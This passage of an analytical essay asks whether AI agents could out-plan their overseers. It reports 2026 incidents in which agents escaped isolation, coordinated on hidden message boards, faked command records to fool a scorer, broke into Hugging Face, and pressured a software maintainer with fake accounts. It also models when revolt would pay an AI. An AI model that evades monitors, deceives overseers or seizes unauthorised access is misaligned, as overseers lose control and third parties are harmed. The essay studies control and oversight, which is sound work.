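times the original improvement. Feedback that is five to ten times too weak corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would make an improvement only 11% to 25% larger in the end. At r = 1 the gains would never die away, and above 1 they would grow.

METR's estimate doesn't refute this, because AI could double the speed of research once and then add little more. But it does count against Naam's separate claim that there were no signs of a runaway acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that the question needs better data.

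Agents could become better strategists than people without an explosion. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, has no settled view on whether an explosion is coming, but he expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon either way. Naam may well be right about the loop, but the furniture maker could still end up with an agent that its manager can't match.

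In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the measured progress is of the right kind. METR's figures rest largely on tasks with answers that software can check, and developers train models specifically for such tasks. Salvaggio cites an experiment from summer 2026 in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they failed to take in feedback or to drop an approach that clearly wasn't working. Narayanan, whose group has run similar research with similar results, acknowledges that AI may overcome these limits soon.

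Persisting with a failing plan is a serious weakness in a strategist as well as a scientist. If agents keep this weakness, the question can wait longer than the 2027 dates suggest. But an agent that can't choose a good research question may still be able to time a purchase request well.

One of the deferring answer's own forecasts has already proved partly wrong. In the joint essay, both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The forecasters could reply that people chose the problems, or that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, and Narayanan has long expected AI to do best where checking is easy. Those replies have some force for biology, where experiments take time, but for mathematics the forecast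 was wrong by more than two years. Because both groups made the forecast, the error doesn't favour the *AI 2027* side in general. It does show the danger of a loosely worded trigger, because people can still argue after the event about whether "independently" or "science" applies.

### Time to respond, and someone to do it

Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. If superior planners would otherwise have arrived two years after the trigger, doubling the pace leaves one year, and continuing acceleration leaves less. Experts may also be late to notice the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

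Narayanan's main reason for expecting slow effects makes this problem harder. In the keynote, Narayanan recalls that factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and expects workplaces to take decades to adapt to AI. But auditors, regulators and courts are institutions too. If a firm needs 20 years to learn how to use agents, it seems optimistic to expect a regulator to learn how to restrain much better ones in 12 months. Slow adoption protects people in the meantime by keeping agents out of important jobs, but it protects them least inside AI companies, which adopt AI fastest and are where a closed loop would begin. As Salvaggio notes, Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged.

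The companies could act first, since they would see the trigger first. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period over self-improvement concerns. *The Wire* also relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI has called for a slower pace without committing to specific measures.

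Two weeks is long enough to run more tests, but far too short to train inspectors or pass a law. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion while it judged whether it had crossed its own threshold. A company in that position may still judge honestly, and Anthropic did give METR unusual access and warn investors. But under ordinary precedent, the firm that would lose money by such a decision doesn't normally get to make it, just as mine owners did not get to decide when their mines were too dangerous to work.

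METR can report that a company has crossed a line, but it can't make the company stop. Governments could, if they knew the line had been crossed. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an established method that would get around the redactions. The joint essay, whose authors disagree about much else, calls for governments to build the expertise to track AI development and to look out for rapid improvement happening in secret. Without that expertise, only the companies would be in a position to judge when the question can no longer wait.

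### The cost of being late

Waiting is often sensible, because people who wait learn more and may never need to prepare. Whether it is sensible here depends on how likely the warning is to come too late.

Suppose preparing means a loss of 1, being caught unprepared means a loss of 100, and there is a 20% chance that superior planners arrive in the period under discussion. If the warning always comes in time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2, because people have to prepare only one time in five. If there is a 10% chance that the warning comes too late, the expected loss from waiting is about 2.2, more than twice the loss from preparing now. The two losses are equal when that chance is about 4%. But if preparing means a loss of 10, they are equal at about 44%.

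The numbers are invented, but they show why both sides have a point. The evidence from Anthropic makes a 4% chance that warning comes late look very optimistic, so people should now take precautions that impose little burden. More burdensome ones, such as restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, need a stronger case.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to drastic measures is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. They favour early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of incidents and more technical expertise in government, all of which would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. The joint essay adds independent audits during and after training, and a ban on giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems. It also recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. The furniture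 maker could follow the same approach by keeping one experienced buyer who still knows the suppliers. She would be equally useful whether the agent began to deceive the company or the ordering system crashed.

This is a strong reply to the charge that deferring the question means doing nothing. It also provides much of what waiting requires, since audits and whistleblowers make the trigger easier to detect and expert officials can respond to it sooner.

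The argument that the question can wait doesn't hold for every policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures that build resilience in a normal world, such as promoting competition and releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. People who adopt those measures have taken a side on whether AI could out-plan us, the question they meant to leave open. *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. On that view, no amount of auditing would make it safe to put off alignment research.

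Even using agents more widely has mixed effects. Both groups consider it generally good, partly because people learn about the technology's weaknesses by working with it. After five years the furniture maker will know a lot about how its agent fails. But it may also have no other way to buy timber, and in that case tightening the agent's permissions would disrupt the business far more than it would today.

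## Keeping power from systems more capable than their overseers

A furniture maker that has stopped waiting may already have an AI agent that plans better than the manager overseeing it. Defenders of ordinary precedent can concede that the agent does plan better and still argue that the company should not give it power.

### Two steps from capability to loss of control

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps. AI systems become more capable and gain power as a result, and then people lose control of them. People can intervene at either step. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a capable enough system, so they work on alignment, hoping that a very powerful system will at least not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't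 trust alignment as the main defence, and instead want to stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

They also accept that capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, and for this purpose they consider it irrelevant whether the systems end up humanlike or superhuman. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion depend on a limit to what AI can do, but this argument needs only the claim that ability does not bring power by itself. That claim could be true even if none of the supposed limits on AI's ability exist.

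Blocking the first step often means placing a defence at the point where a plan is carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor would address the risk of AI-designed bioweapons mainly by screening purchases of the materials, since someone with a perfect design still has to get it made. They also favour decentralising power, as well as good controls on each agent, because an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could do enormous damage by mistake.

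This argument is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in their 2025 guide. They hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives companies, regulators and individuals many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

This is right but incomplete. A purchasing agent that doubled its skill would still have a $50,000 budget, and a system that designed a new drug would still have to wait months to learn whether it worked in patients. But the furniture maker's finance director could raise the budget at any time, whereas nobody can make patients respond to a drug faster. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, which combines a fact with a recommendation. A limit that depends on someone's decision lasts only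 as long as people follow the recommendation. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to loosen such limits, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

As a rough model, an agent's power is its skill multiplied by its access, and access can grow. If an agent gains 5% more access each month, through a slightly higher limit or a new login, it will have about 80% more after a year and nearly 19 times as much after five years, even if no single request looked alarming.

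### Superhuman ability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler describes how people might use very capable AI without creating a powerful agent. He argues that a collection of services could provide superhuman ability at any task, including AI research. Each service does a particular job with fixed time and resources, delivers the result and stops. It may be far better at the job than any person, but it has no continuing project of its own.

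Drexler's 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model* explains how such services could carry out a large task. Some models propose plans, and a varied set of others criticise them. People choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in pieces, each with its own schedule and budget. At the furniture maker, one model might propose ten ways to buy next quarter's timber, and a model from a different developer would look for problems in them. The manager would pick one, and a third system would place only those orders. All three systems could be better planners than she is.

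A planning model might still slant its advice to get its way. Drexler replies that developers can train advisers to give good advice rather than to get their advice accepted. These goals do differ, but developers often can't tell whether advice was good until much later, and in the meantime they are tempted to reward whatever people like.

The models might also collude. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Drexler argues that collusion would be hard to sustain among many systems that differ in their training and roles, can't communicate freely, and may be rewarded for exposing one another.

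Drexler therefore concedes almost everything about AI's ability, and denies only that this ability must belong to a single agent with lasting goals. This is probably the most complete version of the answer that accepts that AI could out-plan us. However, it needs a further condition, because a firm whose competitors let one agent run the whole purchasing department may feel it must do the same.

### Whether skill brings power

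Swedish data suggest that cleverness does not reliably bring power. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the scores of more than a million men, tested for military service at about 18, with records of who later became a chief executive. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, about level with doctors, and in the top 5% on a measure that also included height and a psychologist's assessment of character. But for every large-company chief executive, there were more than 100 men in management who had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive and did not get such a job.

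So plenty of very able people don't end up in charge, but the same figures show a large advantage. Half of the chief executives came from the top 17%, so a man in that group was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it. By the same calculation, a man in the top 5% on the combined measure was about 19 times as likely.

We can't learn much from either comparison about an agent far outside the human range. The test also didn't measure strategic capability, and many clever men may have preferred to do something else. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that whoever is cleverest will automatically get power.

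Daniel Kokotajlo offers counter-examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with forces that were tiny compared with the region's populations. These ports gave Portugal great influence over Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo concludes that a small group with modest advantages in technology and cunning can sometimes take over a much larger society. Afonso is the most useful of the three examples because imported disease, a common explanation for the Spanish conquests, doesn't explain his success. People around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

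These examples are successes, but many similar expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four survived. The successful conquerors also began with ships, cannon and armour, which gave them far more power than read access to a stock list gives an AI agent.

Cortés is a closer precedent for the furniture maker than he may seem, because he had an overseer, Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Velázquez gave him command of the expedition, then became suspicious and tried to take it back. Cortés already had the ships and the men, so he sailed anyway. In Mexico his followers founded a town, and its council gave him a new command that did not depend on Velázquez. When Velázquez sent Narváez with a larger force to arrest him in 1520, Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited most of his soldiers.

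Velázquez revoked Cortés's permission after Cortés no longer needed it. So overseers who want to block the first step have to act while the agent still depends on something they can take away.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 tested whether people actually keep power from AI agents. The larger began at OpenAI and involved unreleased models. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet during training in May and June, and again in cybersecurity tests in July.

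Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR and the research group Redwood Research investigate the attack on Hugging Face, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents formed large teams and about 700 of them worked together on the attack (Cotra, 2026). The agents' main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week.

Most of the attackers did not need the answers to their test questions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a cheat that worked on the whole test in less than four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got their answers, so they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

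OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May. In late May, one team noticed agents sending messages and using the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs unintentionally erased the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

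The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. In the meantime, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a research cluster. Staff began investigating only after a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

OpenAI then quarantined the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alert. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack and provide $100 million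 worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

Governments can also restrict AI companies, however skilled the companies' models are. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, later than planned because the government asked it to wait. But both measures restricted only releases, and the agents attacked from inside OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

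That is awkward for the claim that risks arise at deployment. In their essay on the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are. This unevenness matters for the conceding answer because an agent that is good at hacking may be able to take access nobody would have granted it, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

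### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The other incident, also in July, happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI asked agents to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left internet access on and some safety filters off to find out what the models could do.

UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports a total of 19 separate actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

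UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious attempt, an attack on a real software project. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that it hadn't anticipated such severe behaviour and that some of it was "potentially deceptive", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's staff then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour they might have missed, and began adding real-time monitoring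 and finer network controls.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

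An overseer who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could easily believe such an excuse, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### Superior planning or weak limits

Cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed the incidents on companies that failed to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree, and say known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. They want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and think extra spending on control will achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They don't consider control a solved problem, but are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough in it.

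Much of OpenAI's evidence supports the charge that the limits were weak. OpenAI was not running its monitors for agents' written reasoning on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this estimate may be too favorable because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

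The agents also planned badly. They had the correct answers days before they finished attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so their work did not improve their scores. They caused an outage that attracted attention, interfered with one another, and left a huge written record. Kapoor and Narayanan think this supports their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while agents are still far from causing serious harm.

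Cotra finds the same behaviour much more alarming. Agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent faked its records so that it appeared to run one command while it ran another. The fakes the investigators saw were fairly obvious, but the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

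Cotra says that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company by about February 2027. The percentage is hard to assess because nobody knows how far away takeover is, or whether progress towards it is steady. Her point about concealment is stronger, since the agents in the incident weren't trying to hide from people, and their poor concealment is therefore weak evidence of how well agents could hide if they tried.

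Some critics think the vocabulary exaggerates what happened. Sinha objects to phrases such as "rogue agency". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint about a popular retelling that described the agents as secret "civilizations". Seth nevertheless thinks the incident shows that testing and isolation need massive improvements. Whatever we call the agents, they obtained access that no one had meant to give them.

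Neither incident demonstrates strategic superiority, because the overseers were not using all their tools. OpenAI had left some of its best monitors off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. For the same reason, even a proof that AI would never out-plan people would not have prevented either incident. Control also requires overseers to set good limits, check that they work and respond to warnings.

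The break-in also raises a problem for Drexler's services. Each agent had a fixed task and a workspace that was supposed to be separate, much as Drexler recommends, but limiting the task didn't limit the agents' methods. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept looking for a way to succeed. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which is a form of alignment. So keeping a service within its bounds may take some alignment as well as external limits.

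Drexler could reply that this was a poor test of his scheme, which calls for different models in different roles. One model drove most of the attack, and OpenAI believes that its habit of unauthorised cooperation grew out of training agents to work together. Some agents still refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. A more varied group might have cooperated less, but relying on that without testing it would be risky.

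### The people who hold the permissions

In the British incident, the last barrier was a maintainer who refused. Human attackers have got past other maintainers. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems, while other accounts pressed its overstretched maintainer to share control. The maintainer eventually did, and Jia Tan added a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Mythos 5's attempt to pressure a maintainer failed, but a more patient agent could first spend two years making useful contributions to gain the maintainer's trust.

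The Hugging Face agents also manipulated one another. One paused when it recognised that an attack was unauthorised. Another then posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. People can also mistake a confident message with a tight deadline for an instruction from someone in charge.

People can also hand over influence without formally deciding to. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and notes that this largely bypassed their institutions. A hospital may take years to approve an AI diagnostic tool while its doctors ask a chatbot about their patients every day. The doctors still make the decisions, so the AI has no formal power, but it may influence those decisions a good deal. The Project also notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million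 with four AI companies in 2025. Armed forces have more power to hand over than almost anyone, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

Keeping power from agents therefore requires the people who control access to be good enough at resisting persuasion and deception, but it doesn't require a limit on AI's general ability. AI has already beaten champion debaters at changing opinions, though not yet in a test where people had to act against their own interests. If an agent could reliably talk people into giving it access, the distinction between capability and power would offer little protection.

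The furniture maker could make itself harder to persuade by requiring two signatures for any increase in the agent's spending limit, one of them from an executive who never reads the agent's messages. This would be a good defence against flattery, false urgency and clever arguments. But that executive would still see the agent's results, and a good enough planner could use those to win the executive over.

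## Whether law and bargaining can bind a stronger party

A furniture maker buys some of its timber from a supplier a hundred times its size. The supplier could keep the deposit and deliver nothing, and it has much better lawyers. It delivers anyway because it wants next year's orders and a court would make it pay. Some writers think superior AI agents would obey rules for similar reasons. On this view, people don't have to out-plan the agents or keep all power from them, as long as obeying is worth more to an agent than revolting.

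The supplier is an imperfect precedent because the court that enforces the contract has more force than either company. If agents could outwit both the furniture maker and the courts, no higher authority could hold the two sides to their agreement.

### Whether law needs rough equality

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes derives the need for government from people's equality. People differ in strength and wit, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Nobody is safe, so everybody has a reason to accept a common power that keeps order. This argument requires people to be equal in their power to harm one another, not in their abilities. An agent that plans better than anyone would therefore have the same reason to accept law, but only if people could switch it off by acting secretly or together. Hobbes also holds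 that the covenant does not bind the sovereign it creates, which is worrying if an AI system becomes the sovereign.

In the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only by our permission. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in this stronger position, and to throw off all restraints of justice. If an AI were sufficiently superior to people, we would be in the creatures' position and would depend on the AI's kindness, which is a matter of alignment rather than law.

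In the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart includes "approximate equality" among the facts about people that explain why legal systems restrict violence and protect property. No one is powerful enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. Hart treats this equality as a fact that could have been otherwise. It doesn't hold among states, which differ so much in strength that organised sanctions can't work among them as they do among citizens. Strong states still keep most of their treaties because they want others to keep theirs, but a weak neighbour would be unwise to rely on this when the strong state cares a great deal about the outcome.

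AI agents don't sleep, but they need electricity, chips and, for now, people to maintain both. While they depend on people, they are vulnerable in roughly Hart's sense, however well they plan. So law between unequal parties seems possible if the weaker party can still hurt or help the stronger one. The danger is that an agent that can out-plan us could use that ability to escape its dependence on us.

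### Hanson's case for law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what future machines will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compares living with them to moving abroad. Most people would choose a country where they could earn a living without being robbed, and would give little thought to the inhabitants' values. Once machines far surpass us, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the machines keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable place in a vast, rich world.

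In this argument, Hanson accepts that machines will be superior and asks only that they share a law with us, but he does not explain why they would use the same law with us as they use among themselves.

In a 2019 post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson draws on the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can often extract more than the job would otherwise pay, an excess called an agency rent. Economists typically assume in their models that agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. According to Hanson, economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide more, when results are noisy, when nobody else can do the job, and when they can easily coordinate with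 one another.

Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be better off with a less capable minister.

An able guardian can protect a child king or depose him, and English history has examples of both. Henry III was nine when he became king in 1216, during a civil war, and his very able regent, William Marshal, won the war for him. Edward V was twelve in 1483 when his uncle Richard, who was also very able, became his protector. Richard took the throne within three months, and the boy disappeared. Ability made Marshal more useful and Richard more dangerous, so whether a child does better on average with an abler guardian depends on how many guardians would use their ability against the child.

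All else would probably not be equal with AI agents either. A better strategist is better at hiding what it does, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face formed teams easily.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined Hanson's evidence. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the agent reasons better than the principal. Nearly all the models in this literature also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. In such a model, the purchasing manager would know every trick her agent could try and be unsure only which one it was using.

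The economist Daniel Garrett described how rewarding an AI system can go wrong when its owner doesn't know everything it could do. Suppose the owner rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware of a chemical reaction that would do this but indirectly kill everyone. The reward could then be an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thinks economists have given such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so immediately, and he warns against reading their models as proof that such an outcome can't happen.

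So the literature finds modest rents partly because it leaves out principals who can be taken by surprise. Carlier and Davidson do see some forces that favour Hanson's view. AI systems are easy to copy, for instance, so competition between agents might keep their rents low.

The models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson answer that people who found they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems would promptly stop using them. This is plausible if a purchasing agent openly overcharges, but not if nobody notices its breaches.

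How agents use their rents may matter more than how large the rents are. Paul Christiano, whose account of AI risk Hanson was criticising, told Carlier and Davidson that AI would probably make people richer, much as China's rise has made Americans richer. But AI systems would also gain wealth and influence, which they could later use in a conflict. Principal-agent models describe how much an agent can extract, but not whether it spends the money on weapons.

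### When revolt pays

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI system that is indifferent to people and unsure whether it could defeat them has less reason to fight than a very powerful one, because poor odds make cooperation more attractive. The weaker system's choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with winning or losing a conflict.

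We can write this as a calculation. Suppose a revolt would be worth V to the agent if it succeeded and L if it failed, and that the agent's chance of success is q. If continued compliance is worth C, revolt pays on average when

qV + (1 − q)L > C.

Suppose a successful revolt is worth 100 to an agent (V), a failed one 0 (L), and compliance 40 (C). Revolt then has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds 0.4. If people make compliance worth 70, the threshold rises to 0.7. An agent with an even chance of winning would therefore revolt when compliance is worth 40 but comply when it is worth 70.

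An agent that is better at planning, persuading and hiding is more likely to succeed in a revolt, so strategic skill raises q, but it doesn't make the agent any more satisfied with 70. People would have to offer 90 to an agent with a 90% chance of winning, and 99 to one with a 99% chance. If 100 stands for control of everything, people would have to give up nearly all control to keep the peace.

Shulman suggests building systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy. If a modest supply of computing power were worth 95 to an agent and the whole world were worth 100, the agent would risk its supply to seize the world only if its chance of success were above 95%. This would leave people with nearly everything, but developers would have to shape what the agent wants, which is a form of alignment.

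The damage that a war would do also gives the weaker side bargaining power. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which war between people and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of taking the rest. Each side can expect 40% from war, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. If we raise the AI side's chance of winning to 90%, it can expect 72% from war and people 8%. A split acceptable to both would then leave people with between 8% and 28%. Even if the AI side were certain to win, it could still gain by leaving people a little under 20%, because war would destroy that much. An AI that could win without damage would have no such reason to leave them anything.

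Overseers may find it hard to tell how close an agent is to its threshold. In the example with a threshold of 0.4, an agent with a 39% chance of success behaves just as well as one with a 5% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued that a misaligned AI might show no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of victory. An economist replying on Econlib (2016) agreed, but doubted that AI would gain ability as fast as Yudkowsky feared.

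If people expect q to keep rising, they also have a reason to act before their position gets worse, and the agent has a reason to expect them to. The EA Foundation points out that failed bargaining could do far more harm as the parties become more capable. It also notes that AI may change the parties' ability to make credible commitments. That might help, for example if people could inspect an agent's code and confirm that it would keep a promise.

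### Giving agents something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that current law makes compliance worth very little to an AI with goals of its own. The AI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to replace or retrain it once a better-behaved version is available. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, with invented payoffs in which only the order matters:

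| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Shutting the AI down or changing its goals counts as an attack by people. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

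Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. A right not to be deleted helps little more, because the AI's owner could keep it in existence while giving nearly all the computers to its successor, and the AI would have no reason to trust people to honour the right for long.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. An AI could then sell people a cure for a disease in return for computing power. Each trade would benefit both sides, and over many years the gains could exceed what either would get by attacking. But mutual attack would remain a stable outcome, since neither side would want to be caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people can still easily dominate AI systems. People would have to give something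 up to grant the rights then, so doing it would signal that they mean to cooperate.

Bargaining works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even with someone worse at every job. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of chips. It could use robots to repair its servers better than people can, but it hires people because the computing power needed to steer the robots is more useful in the search for primes. If the AI is short of energy instead, hiring people is a bad trade because they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply.

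Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. A horse could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein make their strongest claims about AI systems of moderate power, which might defeat people but would run a real risk in trying. They concede that rights would make no difference if a system could reliably overpower humanity: "We are dead either way." They also recognise that a moderately powerful system could use its earnings to become an overwhelming one. So they would attach duties to the rights, such as bans on self-improvement without human oversight and on investment in weapons or political influence. Systems might also have to disclose how they use computing power.

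If an agent could hide its purchases, regulators would struggle to enforce those duties. Salib and Goldstein's other suggestions depend less on catching the agent. For example, people could prepare an emergency system to cripple production of the most advanced chips, which might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people. The AI would then gain less from a revolt, even if it succeeded.

The proposal to let agents have their own money conflicts with the policy of keeping power from them. If the furniture maker's agent had its own bank account, the $50,000 limit would apply only to the company's money. The agent would have more to lose from breaking the law, but it could also hire people to help it. Overseers can't fully follow both approaches, and it would be hard to take the money back from an agent that was already rich.

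### Armies that obey governments

Civilian control of the armed forces is a case of a weaker party ruling a stronger one. Most armies could overpower the politicians who pay them, yet in many countries they have obeyed them for generations. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to remove it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma.

Elsewhere the record is much worse. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. Coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

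McMahon and Slantchev model a ruler who chooses a general and decides how much to spend on the army. The general's strength is his skill multiplied by his resources. If he attempts a coup, he must beat the ruler's guards and then the foreign enemy that threatened the ruler. In each fight, his chance of winning is his strength divided by the combined strength of both sides.

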